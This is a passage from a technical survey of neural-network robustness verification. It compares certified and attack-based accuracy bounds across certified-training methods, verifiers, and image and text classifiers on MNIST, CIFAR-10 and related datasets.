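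An older, incomplete verifier that Raghunathan and colleagues had published with the network proved robustness for 372 of the images on which the complete verifier timed out. Counting those proofs lowers the upper bound on the error from 30.81% to 27.09%.

The old bounds, 11.51% from PGD and 34.77% from that incomplete verifier, had left 2,326 images undecided. With all the results combined, they divide as follows:

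| Status after combining the results | Images | Share of the old gap |
|---|---:|---:|
| Not robust, missed by PGD | 285 | 12% |
| Robust, missed by the incomplete verifier | 768 | 33% |
| Still undecided | 1,273 | 55% |

The attack's share of the old gap could therefore be anywhere from 12% to 67%. Later evidence suggests it is towards the lower end. On 1,000 of the test images, the newer semidefinite verifier described earlier closed 15 of the 20 points in the gap, so verifier looseness accounted for at least 15 points.

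Tjeng and colleagues also tried making the network easier to verify. They set the smallest 80% of the weights in its first layer and the smallest 25% in its second to zero, and rescaled the rest. Ordinary error rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%, while the share of images that timed out fell from 16.45% to 3.23%. The modified network's true robust error lies between 15.03% and 18.26%. This doesn't determine the original network's robust error, but it shows that small weights with little effect on ordinary accuracy can make verification much harder.

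A partial split of the gap can be informative when few images remain undecided. The largest network in the study, a CIFAR-10 classifier with 107,496 ReLU units, had an old gap of 2.00 points at ε = 8/255. PGD gave an error of 76.52%, and the earlier certificate left 78.52% of images unproved. The new bounds on the error are 77.29% and 77.60%, so adversarial examples that PGD missed made up between 39% and 54% of the old gap.

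A tighter verifier can show that part of a gap is due to looseness, even without a new attack. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (2020) reports a certified accuracy of 83.0% and an attack accuracy of 93.4% for an adversarially trained network. Replacing the interval bounds inside the verifier with bounds from CROWN raised the certified accuracy to 91.2%. At least 8.2 of the original 10.4 points were therefore due to looseness. The other 2.2 could come from remaining looseness, adversarial examples that the attack missed, or both.

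### Text classifiers and exhaustive enumeration

An image has a vast number of allowed perturbations, but a sentence may have few enough for a computer to try them all. If an adversary may replace up to three characters with ones from neighbouring keys, the perturbation set is a finite list. Running the classifier on every entry shows whether the sentence is robust, without a verifier or a search heuristic. The resulting accuracy, known as "oracle" or "exhaustive" accuracy, is the true robust accuracy for that perturbation set.

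Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, did this for small convolutional networks that label film-review sentences as positive or negative. They allowed up to three keyboard typos, which required as many as 1,436,026 runs of the network for one sentence. They compared the exact results with HotFlip, an attack that uses gradients to choose which characters or words to replace:

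| Training | Unperturbed accuracy | Accuracy under HotFlip | True robust accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| Adversarial, using HotFlip | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| With interval bounds | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

HotFlip overstated the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy by 49.1 points. This network had learned to resist the attack used to test it, but not other typos in the same set. For the network trained with interval bounds, HotFlip's figure equaled the true value. The two networks' true robust accuracies differ by 47.3 points, although they look about equally robust under HotFlip.

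The attack did much better when the list was shorter. With up to three synonym substitutions per sentence, which give at most 5,136 versions, it overstated the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy by only 2.2 points.

To split a whole gap, an evaluator also needs certified accuracy for the same network and perturbation set. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs*, report all three numbers. An LSTM is a network that reads a sentence word by word and updates an internal state after each word. Their verifier, ARC, propagates intervals for that state and reuses results for edited sentences that begin with the same words. In one experiment, an adversary could duplicate up to two words and replace up to two with synonyms:

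| Training | Certified accuracy | True robust accuracy | Accuracy under HotFlip | Attack's share of gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 0.5% | 55.1% | 64.0% | 14% |
| Adversarial, using HotFlip | 0.0% | 62.0% | 75.9% | 18% |
| With ARC's bounds | 55.4% | 64.0% | 70.0% | 41% |

The adversarially trained network has a certified accuracy of zero and the highest attack accuracy of the three, so from these bounds alone its robust accuracy could lie anywhere in a wide range. The exact column shows that 62.0% of its test inputs are robust. The ARC-trained network has a much smaller gap, and the attack's share of it is larger mainly because training removed most of the verifier's looseness. Over nine combinations of architecture and allowed edits, the attack's share for ARC-trained networks ranges from 6% to 44%.

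The three researchers then kept the ARC-trained network fixed and varied the number of edits of each kind. The gap was 7.5 points with up to one duplication and one synonym, 14.6 points with up to two of each, and 19.4 points with up to three of each. The attack's share of the gap fell from 52% to 41% and then to 36%. In the MNIST results, by contrast, the attack's share was highest at the largest radius. A larger perturbation set is harder for both the attack and the verifier, but which one deteriorates faster depends on the network and the tools.

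Enumeration stopped at three edits of each kind because the lists had become too long. At five edits of each kind, the largest perturbation set contained about 10¹⁰ sentences. ARC still certified 41.7% of the test set, and 67.6% withstood HotFlip, but working out by enumeration how much of that gap comes from each method would take too much computation.

Character edits reach this limit sooner. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020) calculated in an earlier paper, *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*, that deleting up to four characters and replacing up to one with a neighbouring key gives 20,252,321,116 versions of a 300-character string. They therefore allowed edits only in the first 30 or 35 characters of news articles. In film reviews they allowed edits anywhere, but at most one of each kind. Even with these restrictions, HotFlip could greatly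 overestimate robust accuracy. When the edits were one insertion and one substitution, a network trained on HotFlip examples had an attack accuracy of 70.4% and a true robust accuracy of 33.4%.

### What small networks cannot show about large ones

Even among small networks, the true value is known only for those that are easy to verify, and training has a large effect on that. Tjeng and colleagues tested an adversarially trained network with the same 4,804-unit architecture as the four they settled. At ε = 0.1 it had 546 unstable units on an average image, while the network trained with Wong and Kolter's bound had 121. The verifier left 3.00% of its images undecided and took 136 seconds per image, compared with 3.5 for the other network. The five exact splits therefore leave out the kind of network that is most likely to be hard to verify.

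Network depth also makes it hard to generalise. Tjeng and colleagues compared exact distances to the nearest adversarial example with the lower bounds from incomplete verifiers, using ordinarily trained MNIST networks with 20 units per layer. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the best lower bound was less than half the true distance, and the shortfall was greater with three hidden layers than with two. The bounds may well be looser still in networks with dozens of layers, but these results don't show by how much, or how many adversarial examples attacks miss on large images.

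The percentages in the tables above therefore cannot be used to estimate where another network's true robust accuracy lies within its gap. Newer verifiers have nearly closed the gap for some networks where earlier verifiers left it wide, but the inputs that remain undecided may be unusually difficult for both verifiers and attacks.

Exact robust accuracy can sometimes be computed for large models too. In *Robust Encodings*, Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) computed it for classifiers built on BERT, a language model far larger than the networks above. Their perturbation set allows one typo in every word, which gives film reviews an average of 10⁹⁷ versions. Before a sentence reaches BERT, a fixed encoder replaces each word with a representative of a group of words that share typos. Most sentences then have fewer than nine possible encodings, few enough to test them all. Jones and colleagues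 counted a sentence as broken if it had more than 10,000 encodings, as 0.009% of test examples did.

Exact robust accuracy averaged 71.3% over six language tasks, while a beam search, which builds up typos word by word and keeps the most promising candidates, left 73.4% of inputs correctly classified. The attack therefore missed 2.1% of inputs. The method works because the encoder discards most differences between perturbed sentences, but this also lowers accuracy on unperturbed text, which averaged 76.1%, compared with 86.2% for BERT without the encoder. An ordinary BERT classifier has no such encoder, so its exact robust accuracy against the same typos is still infeasible to compute.

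## Typical gaps for networks trained to be verified

Certified training uses a verifier's bounds in the training loss to make the finished network easier to verify, but it usually lowers accuracy on unperturbed inputs. It can bring the verified lower bound and the attack upper bound within a fraction of a percentage point of each other, even on networks too large for exact verification of every image.

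### Training on interval bounds

Ideally, training would minimise the worst-case loss, the largest loss anywhere in B(x). This is as hard to compute as the smallest margin, so training methods replace it with something cheaper. Adversarial training uses the loss at a point x_adv found by an attack, which can't exceed the worst case. Interval training uses a loss that can't fall below it:

loss at x_adv ≤ worst-case loss ≤ interval loss

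To compute the interval loss, the method propagates intervals through the network and obtains a lower bound Lₖ on the true class's lead over each rival class k. It then puts these bounds into the cross-entropy in place of the actual leads:

interval loss = log(1 + Σ over k ≠ y of exp(−Lₖ))

This loss is close to zero only if every Lₖ is well above zero, in which case interval propagation alone proves the image robust.

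A version of the earlier one-input network shows what this does to the weights. Let x lie between −1 and 1, and let the margin be 1.5 − ReLU(wx) − ReLU(−wx) for some positive weight w. The smallest margin is 1.5 − w, but interval propagation gives 1.5 − 2w. At w = 1 the interval bound is −0.5, which does not prove robustness. If training reduces w to 0.7, the bound rises to 0.1 and proves robustness, but the margin then varies less with x, between 0.8 and 1.5 instead of between 0.5 and 1.5. In a real classifier, training to raise the interval bound similarly limits how strongly the network can respond to the features that distinguish one class from another.

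Intervals are the loosest of the common relaxations, but Mao and colleagues report that they are the most effective for training. Tighter relaxations tend to give a loss that is harder to minimise because it is less smooth and more sensitive to small changes in the weights. CROWN-IBP is a compromise that uses intervals for the inner layers and CROWN's linear bounds for the final output.

### Adding an attack to the loss

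Training on the full interval loss restricts the network more than robustness requires. Newer methods relax the restriction by combining intervals with an attack:

- **SABR** runs PGD to find an adversarial point, then propagates intervals only for a small box near that point, inside the original perturbation set.
- **TAPS** splits the network in two. It propagates intervals through the first part and runs PGD on the second, so that the overestimate from one partly cancels the underestimate from the other. STAPS does the same, but starts from SABR's small box.
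- **MTL-IBP**, from *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, takes a weighted average, (1 − α) · (loss at x_adv) + α · (interval loss).

With w = 1, the toy network has a worst-case loss of 0.47 and an interval loss of 0.97. If PGD finds the worst point, the MTL-IBP loss is 0.72 at α = 0.5 and 0.48 at α = 0.01. At α = 0.01, tightening the intervals by shrinking w barely lowers the training loss, because the interval loss has so little weight.

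These mixed losses are neither upper nor lower bounds on the worst-case loss. The certified accuracy is still valid because a sound verifier checks the network after training.

### The gaps in CTBench

Papers on certified training have often copied their competitors' results, even when the verifiers and time limits differed. Mao and colleagues built CTBench to compare the methods under equal conditions. They trained the same seven-layer convolutional network with each method and tuned each method's settings. To verify an image, they tried intervals, then CROWN-IBP, then the branch-and-bound verifier MN-BaB, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The attack accuracies come from AutoAttack for the adversarially trained networks and from the combination of PGD and MN-BaB described earlier for the rest.

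These are the CIFAR-10 results, in per cent, with gaps in percentage points. EDAC is a newer form of adversarial training. The zeros are estimates from ten images.

| Training | Certified, 2/255 | Attack, 2/255 | Gap | Certified, 8/255 | Attack, 8/255 | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| IBP (intervals only) | 55.99 | 56.10 | 0.11 | 35.28 | 35.48 | 0.20 |
| CROWN-IBP | 57.11 | 57.28 | 0.17 | 32.59 | 32.77 | 0.18 |
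| TAPS | 61.27 | 62.62 | 1.35 | 35.25 | 35.69 | 0.44 |
| STAPS | 64.21 | 66.09 | 1.88 | 35.11 | 35.54 | 0.43 |
| SABR | 63.61 | 65.56 | 1.95 | 35.34 | 36.11 | 0.77 |
| MTL-IBP | 64.41 | 67.69 | 3.28 | 35.41 | 36.02 | 0.61 |
| Adversarial, PGD | about 0 | 72.41 | about 72 | about 0 | 35.93 | about 36 |
| Adversarial, EDAC | about 0 | 72.42 | about 72 | about 0 | 42.48 | about 42 |

The test set has 10,000 images, so MTL-IBP's gap of 3.28 points at 2/255 means that 328 images are undecided. For the PGD-trained network at the same radius, the attack fails on roughly 7,200 images, and nearly all of them are undecided.

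CTBench also covers MNIST and TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Each entry below gives certified accuracy, attack accuracy and, in brackets, the gap:

| Training | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| IBP | 98.26, 98.27 (0.01) | 93.80, 94.30 (0.50) | 19.82, 19.84 (0.02) |
| CROWN-IBP | 98.21, 98.23 (0.02) | 93.90, 94.29 (0.39) | 22.14, 22.31 (0.17) |
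| TAPS | 98.52, 98.58 (0.06) | 93.95, 94.66 (0.71) | 21.58, 21.71 (0.13) |
| STAPS | 98.47, 98.50 (0.03) | 93.64, 94.36 (0.72) | 22.31, 22.57 (0.26) |
| SABR | 98.40, 98.47 (0.07) | 93.68, 94.46 (0.78) | 20.96, 21.16 (0.20) |
| MTL-IBP | 98.37, 98.44 (0.07) | 93.90, 94.55 (0.65) | 27.73, 28.49 (0.76) |

On MNIST at ε = 0.1, interval training leaves only one image undecided. Its accuracy under attack is 98.27%, slightly below the 98.97% for PGD training.

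### Why a larger attack term widens the gap

Training a network mainly against attacks does less to keep its intervals narrow, so more of its ReLU units are unstable and the verifier has more cases to split. Mao and colleagues ran three verifiers on the same CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255. They also bounded the share of unstable units from below by sampling points in the perturbation set and from above by interval propagation.

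| Training | Certified by intervals | Certified by CROWN-IBP | Certified by MN-BaB | Attack accuracy | Unstable units |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| IBP | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% | 56.10% | 0.97–1.26% |
| CROWN-IBP | 49.92% | 54.86% | 57.11% | 57.28% | 1.16–1.69% |
| TAPS | 28.22% | 50.14% | 61.27% | 62.62% | 1.00–1.68% |
| STAPS | 0.72% | 30.92% | 64.21% | 66.09% | 1.32–2.64% |
| SABR | 12.12% | 44.79% | 63.61% | 65.56% | 1.37–2.82% |
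| MTL-IBP | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% | 67.69% | 1.53–3.42% |

Interval bounds certify almost as many images as MN-BaB on the IBP-trained network, but almost none on the MTL-IBP network. MTL-IBP's gap would be 67 points with interval bounds alone and 44 with CROWN-IBP bounds. It is 3.28 points because branch and bound succeeds on thousands of images. Ranking the networks by gap gives the same order as ranking them by share of unstable units, except that the TAPS and CROWN-IBP networks swap places.

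The settings also explain why the mixed methods leave wider gaps at 2/255 than at 8/255. Mao and colleagues tuned each method for certified accuracy. The best weight on MTL-IBP's interval loss was 0.01 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255. The best radius for SABR's box was 0.1 times the training radius at 2/255 and 0.7 times at 8/255. When the perturbation set is small, branch and bound can make up for loose intervals, so training can concentrate on the attack. At the larger radius it apparently can't, and settings that leave the intervals loose reduce certified accuracy.

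*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* tests this more directly by changing only the interval weight. On TinyImageNet, lowering the weight from 0.05 towards 0.0005 raised both accuracy on unperturbed images and accuracy under AutoAttack. Certified accuracy also rose at first but then fell steeply, which widened the gap because accuracy under attack was still rising.

Loose verifier bounds probably account for more of the remaining gaps than missed attacks do. Mao and colleagues found that certified training makes the loss less fragmented, with fewer changes of slope within the perturbation set, which should help gradient-based attacks. Another verifier of the same type would probably settle few of the undecided images. In one comparison at 2/255, MN-BaB and the OVAL verifier disagreed on only 15 of 10,000 images.

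### A narrow gap can sit at a low accuracy

A classifier that gives every CIFAR-10 image the same label has certified accuracy and attack accuracy of exactly 10%, because the test set contains equal numbers of images from ten classes, so its gap is zero. The gap measures how precisely robust accuracy is known, and robust accuracy may be poor even when the gap is small.

At 8/255, the IBP-trained network misclassifies 51.49% of unperturbed images, compared with 8.73% for the same architecture with ordinary training. Attacks on the IBP-trained network succeed for another 13.03% of images, the verifier proves 35.28% robust, and 0.20% remain undecided. The evaluation is therefore nearly exact, but it shows that almost two thirds of the images are not robustly classified.

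A network with a wider gap can also be more robust. At 2/255, MTL-IBP leaves about thirty times as many images undecided as IBP does, but its network is robust on at least 64.41% of images, compared with at most 56.10% for IBP.

The methods mostly succeed and fail on the same images. At 8/255, all six certified-training networks failed certification on 5,206 of the 10,000 test images, and all six passed on 2,268. If their failures were independent, the expected numbers would be 766 and 18. Some images seem hard for the whole family of methods, which may be one reason why five of the six certified accuracies lie between 35.1% and 35.5%. Differences that small are weak evidence that one method is better than another, because certified accuracy at this radius varies between random seeds with a standard deviation of 0.18 to 0.62 points.

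Certified training doesn't always lower attack accuracy. At 8/255, SABR reaches 36.11%, slightly above the 35.93% from PGD training. Using shallower networks and longer training, De Palma and colleagues found that pure interval training could beat adversarial training with ten-step PGD at large radii on CIFAR-10. The strongest adversarial training method, EDAC, is still ahead, with 42.48% in CTBench.

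### Comparing the whole trade-off

Each method has settings that trade unperturbed accuracy against certified accuracy, so comparing one network per method can mislead. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) compares each method's Pareto front, which is the set of networks that no other network from the same method matches or beats on both accuracies.

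They found each front with an automated search over the training settings, running 100 trials for each of three random seeds. Branch and bound was too slow to run on every trial, so the search used certified accuracy from intervals, CROWN-IBP and CROWN instead. They then ran α,β-CROWN on the networks at the front, for up to 1,000 seconds per image.

The search found better settings for some older methods. These are selected networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255:

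| Training | Unperturbed, CTBench | Certified, CTBench | Unperturbed, new search | Certified, new search |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% | 69.18% | 55.99% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60% | 57.11% | 76.33% | 60.94% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 63.61% | 80.15% | 64.44% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 79.87% | 64.54% |

Only SABR and MTL-IBP contribute to the combined front at 2/255. SABR generally gives the highest unperturbed accuracy, and MTL-IBP the highest certified accuracy by a small margin. At 8/255 all four methods contribute, and Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled. Each setting was trained only once during the search, so some networks may be on a front because of a lucky run. The researchers treat differences from earlier results as significant only if they exceed 0.5 points.

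Their appendix also gives attack accuracies for networks retrained with previously published settings. The certified figures come from CROWN without branch and bound, so the gaps are much wider than CTBench's:

| Training | Certified, 2/255 | Attack, 2/255 | Gap | Certified, 8/255 | Attack, 8/255 | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| IBP | 53.21% | 57.50% | 4.29 | 33.63% | 36.93% | 3.30 |
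| CROWN-IBP | 53.97% | 57.82% | 3.85 | 33.13% | 35.68% | 2.55 |
| SABR | 46.29% | 64.06% | 17.77 | 34.47% | 38.77% | 4.30 |
| MTL-IBP | 50.09% | 68.76% | 18.67 | 32.33% | 38.06% | 5.73 |

The mixed methods again have the widest gaps. At 8/255, the accuracies under attack are 1.5 to 2.9 points higher than CTBench's, which could be because the attack is weaker, the networks differ, or both.

### Tuning on test data, and the time limit

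Researchers in this field commonly choose training settings by their results on the test set. CTBench does this, and Kaulen and colleagues did the same in their main comparison to keep their results comparable. They then repeated the CIFAR-10 search with 20% of the training images held out for validation, and used the test set only for the final evaluation.

The fronts tuned on test data always dominated those tuned on validation data at 2/255, and almost always at 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated how well these methods perform on new images. Holding back a fifth of the training images may also have lowered the results somewhat, if the final networks never trained on them.

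Certificates remain valid when settings are tuned on the test set, and the two bounds still enclose robust accuracy on that set. But this tuning favours networks that happen to do well on those images, so both bounds may be too high for images from the same source that weren't used for tuning.

Kaulen and colleagues also cut α,β-CROWN's limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image. The CIFAR-10 fronts stayed essentially the same, so the comparison between methods did not change. At 2/255, total verification time fell from 1,311 to 208 hours for MTL-IBP and from 1,585 to 227 hours for SABR. These reductions are about sixfold and sevenfold, although the paper reports more than tenfold. TinyImageNet needed a limit of 250 seconds.

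A verification time limit of 100 seconds is enough for choosing between training methods on CIFAR-10, but it gives lower certified accuracies, and so wider gaps, than a limit of 1,000 seconds would. The extra time matters most for networks that depend on branch and bound. With the longer limit, verification at 2/255 took an average of 47 seconds per image for MTL-IBP and 7 seconds for IBP.

### Adversarial distillation

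The highest certified accuracy among ReLU networks in these comparisons at 2/255 comes from AD-CERT, the method proposed in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. It begins with a teacher, an adversarially trained network of the same architecture. The student sees an adversarial image and learns to reproduce the probabilities that the teacher gives to the unperturbed one. The loss is

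(1 − α) · KL(teacher at x ‖ student at x_adv) + α · (interval loss)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal. An ordinary attack loss keeps falling as the true class's lead grows, so it rewards ever larger leads. The teacher's probabilities give the student a finite target instead.

The evaluation used AutoAttack and α,β-CROWN, with an overall limit of 1,000 seconds per image:

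| Dataset and ε | Certified | Attack | Gap | Teacher's attack accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.53% | 98.55% | 0.02 | 98.97% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.98% | 94.64% | 0.66 | 93.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 65.08% | 68.39% | 3.31 | 72.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.84% | 36.69% | 0.85 | 41.99% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 28.19% | 31.14% | 2.95 | 33.16% |

The teachers' certified accuracy is about zero, by the same ten-image estimate as in CTBench. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the student's attack accuracy is 4 points lower than its teacher's, but the student is provably robust on 65% of images. AD-CERT's gaps are similar to MTL-IBP's except on TinyImageNet, where AD-CERT's gap is almost four times as wide. AD-CERT's interval weight on TinyImageNet is 0.005, a tenth of the weight CTBench chose for MTL-IBP.

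The same paper tests CC-DIST, which trains the student on a mixed loss and also to match the teacher's internal features. At 2/255, CC-DIST has a higher attack accuracy than AD-CERT (69.97% against 68.38% in this comparison) but a lower certified accuracy (59.80% against 65.20%). Its gap is 10.17 points, the widest here for any certified-training method evaluated with branch and bound. This may overstate the method's typical gap, because the comparison used settings chosen for AD-CERT. CC-DIST's original paper reported a certified accuracy of 64.60%.

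### Networks with a built-in Lipschitz limit

A network can also be made verifiable through its architecture. Lai and colleagues build theirs, called BRONet, from layers that can't increase ℓ2 distances, including the orthogonal layers described earlier. The whole network then has a Lipschitz constant L of at most 1. The Lipschitz bound given earlier applies with K = √2 · L, so the radius certified for an image is

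ρ = max(0, m(x)) / (√2 · L)

With L = 1, a margin of 0.3 gives a radius of 0.212, or about 54/255, so the image is certified at 36/255 but not at 72/255.

Certified accuracies for the largest BRONet tested on each dataset, trained with a loss designed for such networks, are:

| Dataset | Unperturbed | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
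| CIFAR-10, with generated training images | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| ImageNet | 49.3% | 37.6% | 27.9% | 19.6% |
| ImageNet, with generated training images | 52.3% | 40.7% | 30.3% | 21.6% |

A certificate that takes one run remains practical on ImageNet, whose photographs are far larger than CIFAR-10's. These figures are only lower bounds. Without an attack, the best available upper bound is the unperturbed accuracy, so the first CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy at 36/255 is between 70.6% and 81.6%.

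The radii can't be compared directly with those in the earlier tables. An ℓ2 ball needs a radius of about 111/255 to contain the ℓ∞ ball of radius 2/255 around a CIFAR-10 image. Even the largest radius in the table is slightly too small for that, although it allows much larger changes to a single pixel than the ℓ∞ ball does.

SortNet, an architecture with a built-in limit under the ℓ∞ norm, allows a direct comparison. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* lists its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 as 40.39%. This exceeds the attack accuracy of AD-CERT and of all six certified-training networks in CTBench, so SortNet is more robust than any of them at that radius. At 2/255, SortNet certifies only 56.94%, compared with AD-CERT's 65.08%.

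## Typical gaps for networks trained without a verifier

Ordinary and adversarial training do not use a verifier's bounds, and the resulting networks are usually hard to verify. CTBench estimated the certified accuracy of its adversarially trained networks at about zero. Certified accuracy depends on the verifier as well as the network, and later verifiers have closed most of the gap for some networks where earlier ones proved almost nothing.

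*Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* gives several reasons for verifying a network as it is instead of training it to be verifiable. Some training methods produce networks that resist attacks but are difficult to verify, and engineers often can't easily change the training pipeline of a large production model.

### One set of networks under successive verifiers

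The 2020 paper introduced a set of convolutional networks that later researchers have used as a benchmark. CNN-A has about 10,000 units and 200,000 parameters, and CNN-B has about 20,000 units and 2 million parameters. "Adv" in a network's name means adversarial training, and "Mix" means training on the average of the ordinary and adversarial losses. On CIFAR-10, the training radius was 2.2/255, or 4.4/255 for networks with the suffix "-4".

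On MNIST at ε = 0.3, CNN-A-Adv had an accuracy of 80.0% under attack. A linear program certified 0.2% of the images, while SDP-FO, the paper's semidefinite verifier, certified 43.4%, which reduced the gap from 79.8 to 36.6 points for the same network. These figures are only roughly comparable because the linear program ran on 1,000 test images and SDP-FO on fewer. The paper gives SDP-FO's sample as 100 images, but 43.4% of 100 images is not a whole number. A sample of 500, as in the paper's main experiments, would fit.

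SDP-FO made this possible mainly by using less memory. A standard semidefinite solver would need about 10 petabytes for a network with 10,000 units, whereas SDP-FO's memory use grows in proportion to the number of units. Checking one image against one rival class still took up to three hours on a graphics processor.

Zhou and colleagues compared faster verifiers on seven of these networks, at ε = 0.3 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10. They ran all but PRIMA themselves, with a limit of 200 seconds. GCP-CROWN adds cutting planes, which are extra linear constraints, from an integer-programming solver, while BICCOS derives its own during branch and bound. All figures are percentages except the gaps, which are in points:

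| Network | PRIMA | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS | Attack | Gap after BICCOS |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST CNN-A-Adv | 44.5 | 71.0 | 70.5 | 75.5 | 76.5 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv | 41.5 | 45.5 | 48.5 | 49.0 | 50.0 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv-4 | 45.0 | 46.5 | 48.0 | 48.5 | 49.5 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Mix | 37.5 | 42.5 | 47.5 | 48.5 | 53.0 | 4.5 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Mix-4 | 48.5 | 51.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 57.5 | 1.5 |
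| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv | 38.0 | 47.5 | 49.0 | 54.5 | 65.0 | 10.5 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv-4 | 53.5 | 56.0 | 58.5 | 62.0 | 63.5 | 1.5 |

Averaged over the seven networks, the gap falls from 15.2 points with PRIMA to 7.9 with β-CROWN, 5.5 with GCP-CROWN and 3.0 with BICCOS. Each sample has 200 images, so one image is half a point. The rerun of β-CROWN certified one more MNIST image than the original evaluation, so its figure here is 71.0% instead of the 70.5% given earlier.

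A simpler variant of BICCOS certified 76.5% of the MNIST images, equal to the attack accuracy. If the verifier is sound, exactly 153 of the 200 images are robust, and PGD found an adversarial example for every other correctly classified image. The default version uses more techniques but certified two fewer images, probably because the extra steps used part of the time limit. It averaged 13.4 seconds per image, compared with 5.6 for the simpler variant.

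CNN-B-Adv has the widest remaining gap. Certified accuracy rose from 38.0% to 54.5% while the attack accuracy stayed at 65.0%, so at least 16.5 of the original 27 points came from verifier looseness. The other 10.5 points are 21 images that are still undecided.

The best verifier for one network is not always the best for another. Venus2, a complete verifier from 2021, certified 47.5% on the CIFAR-10 version of CNN-A-Adv, two points more than β-CROWN, but 33.5% on CNN-A-Mix, nine points less than β-CROWN.

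### Training still affects the gap

Even without a verifier in the loss, some choices in training make a network easier to verify. The 2020 paper compared networks trained at the two radii, testing all of them at 2/255 on the same 500 images:

| Network | Unperturbed | Certified by linear program | Certified by SDP-FO | Attack | Gap with SDP-FO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CNN-B-Adv | 80.3% | 2.2% | 32.8% | 64.0% | 31.2 |
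| CNN-B-Adv-4 | 72.0% | 20.4% | 46.0% | 62.0% | 16.0 |
| CNN-A-Mix | 74.2% | 5.8% | 39.6% | 53.0% | 13.4 |
| CNN-A-Mix-4 | 67.8% | 26.8% | 47.8% | 55.6% | 7.8 |

Doubling the training radius roughly halved the gap for both architectures, but it also lowered accuracy on unperturbed images by 6 to 8 points. The difference in gap remains with BICCOS, a stronger verifier, which leaves 10.5 points undecided for CNN-B-Adv and 1.5 for CNN-B-Adv-4. True robust accuracy is between 54.5% and 65.0% for CNN-B-Adv and between 62.0% and 63.5% for CNN-B-Adv-4, so either network could be more robust at 2/255.

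The paper found that Mix training, which includes the ordinary loss, raised unperturbed accuracy but made networks harder to verify with every verifier it used. With BICCOS, the gap is 4.5 points for CNN-A-Mix and 1.0 for CNN-A-Adv.

The gap also depends on network size. CNN-A-Adv and CNN-B-Adv have the same kind of training and the same test radius, but BICCOS leaves a gap ten times as wide on CNN-B-Adv, the larger network. SDP-FO's bounds also loosened as networks grew, and the trend continued in preliminary tests on still larger networks. SDP-FO's developers concluded that scaling further would require a better relaxation or a better way of solving it.

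### The convex relaxation barrier

In 2019, faster solvers seemed unlikely to produce this progress. Salman and colleagues studied verifiers that relax a network one layer at a time, as nearly all the fast methods then available did. For ReLU networks, the tightest such relaxation is the triangle described earlier.

Some researchers had approached the problem differently. Instead of relaxing the network's equations, they moved them into the quantity to be minimised, with adjustable multipliers that penalise any violation. This "dual" approach starts from the exact network, so it might seem able to give a tighter bound. Salman and colleagues proved that under mild conditions it gives the same best bound:

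any layer-wise bound ≤ best layer-wise bound = best dual bound ≤ true smallest margin

They called this shared limit the convex relaxation barrier. To find out how much it mattered in practice, they computed the best layer-wise bound. For every hidden unit, they solved one linear program for its lowest possible input and another for its highest. Using these bounds, they then solved one linear program for each rival class. The programs within a layer don't depend on one another, so a cluster of 1,000 machines could solve them in parallel.

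They compared the result with the fast method of Wong and Kolter, with Tjeng and colleagues' exact search under a one-hour limit, and with PGD. The table converts their error figures to accuracies for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 units:

| Training | ε | Fast linear bound | Best layer-wise bound | Exact search | PGD |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Adversarial | 0.03 | 86.60% | 89.96% | 94.22% | 95.83% |
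| Adversarial | 0.05 | 66.91% | 76.71% | 88.62% | 93.94% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 28.66% | 38.41% | 65.63% | 84.14% |
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 64.89% | 73.59% | 86.52% | 89.94% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 24.15% | 34.30% | 51.33% | 79.63% |
| Ordinary | 0.05 | 0.61% | 2.05% | 5.96% | 46.63% |
| With the linear bound | 0.1 | 81.68% | 82.76% | 85.55% | 86.61% |

For the adversarially trained network at ε = 0.1, the best layer-wise bound raised certified accuracy by about 10 points but left a gap of 46 points. The exact search proved another 27% of the images robust before it ran out of time, so at least 27 points of the gap came from the relaxation. For the network trained with the linear bound, the gap was below 5 points even with the fast method.

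A second experiment measured the largest radius at which each method could certify an image, using ten images per dataset. For MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the smallest radius at which PGD succeeded was 1.5 to 5 times the largest certified radius.

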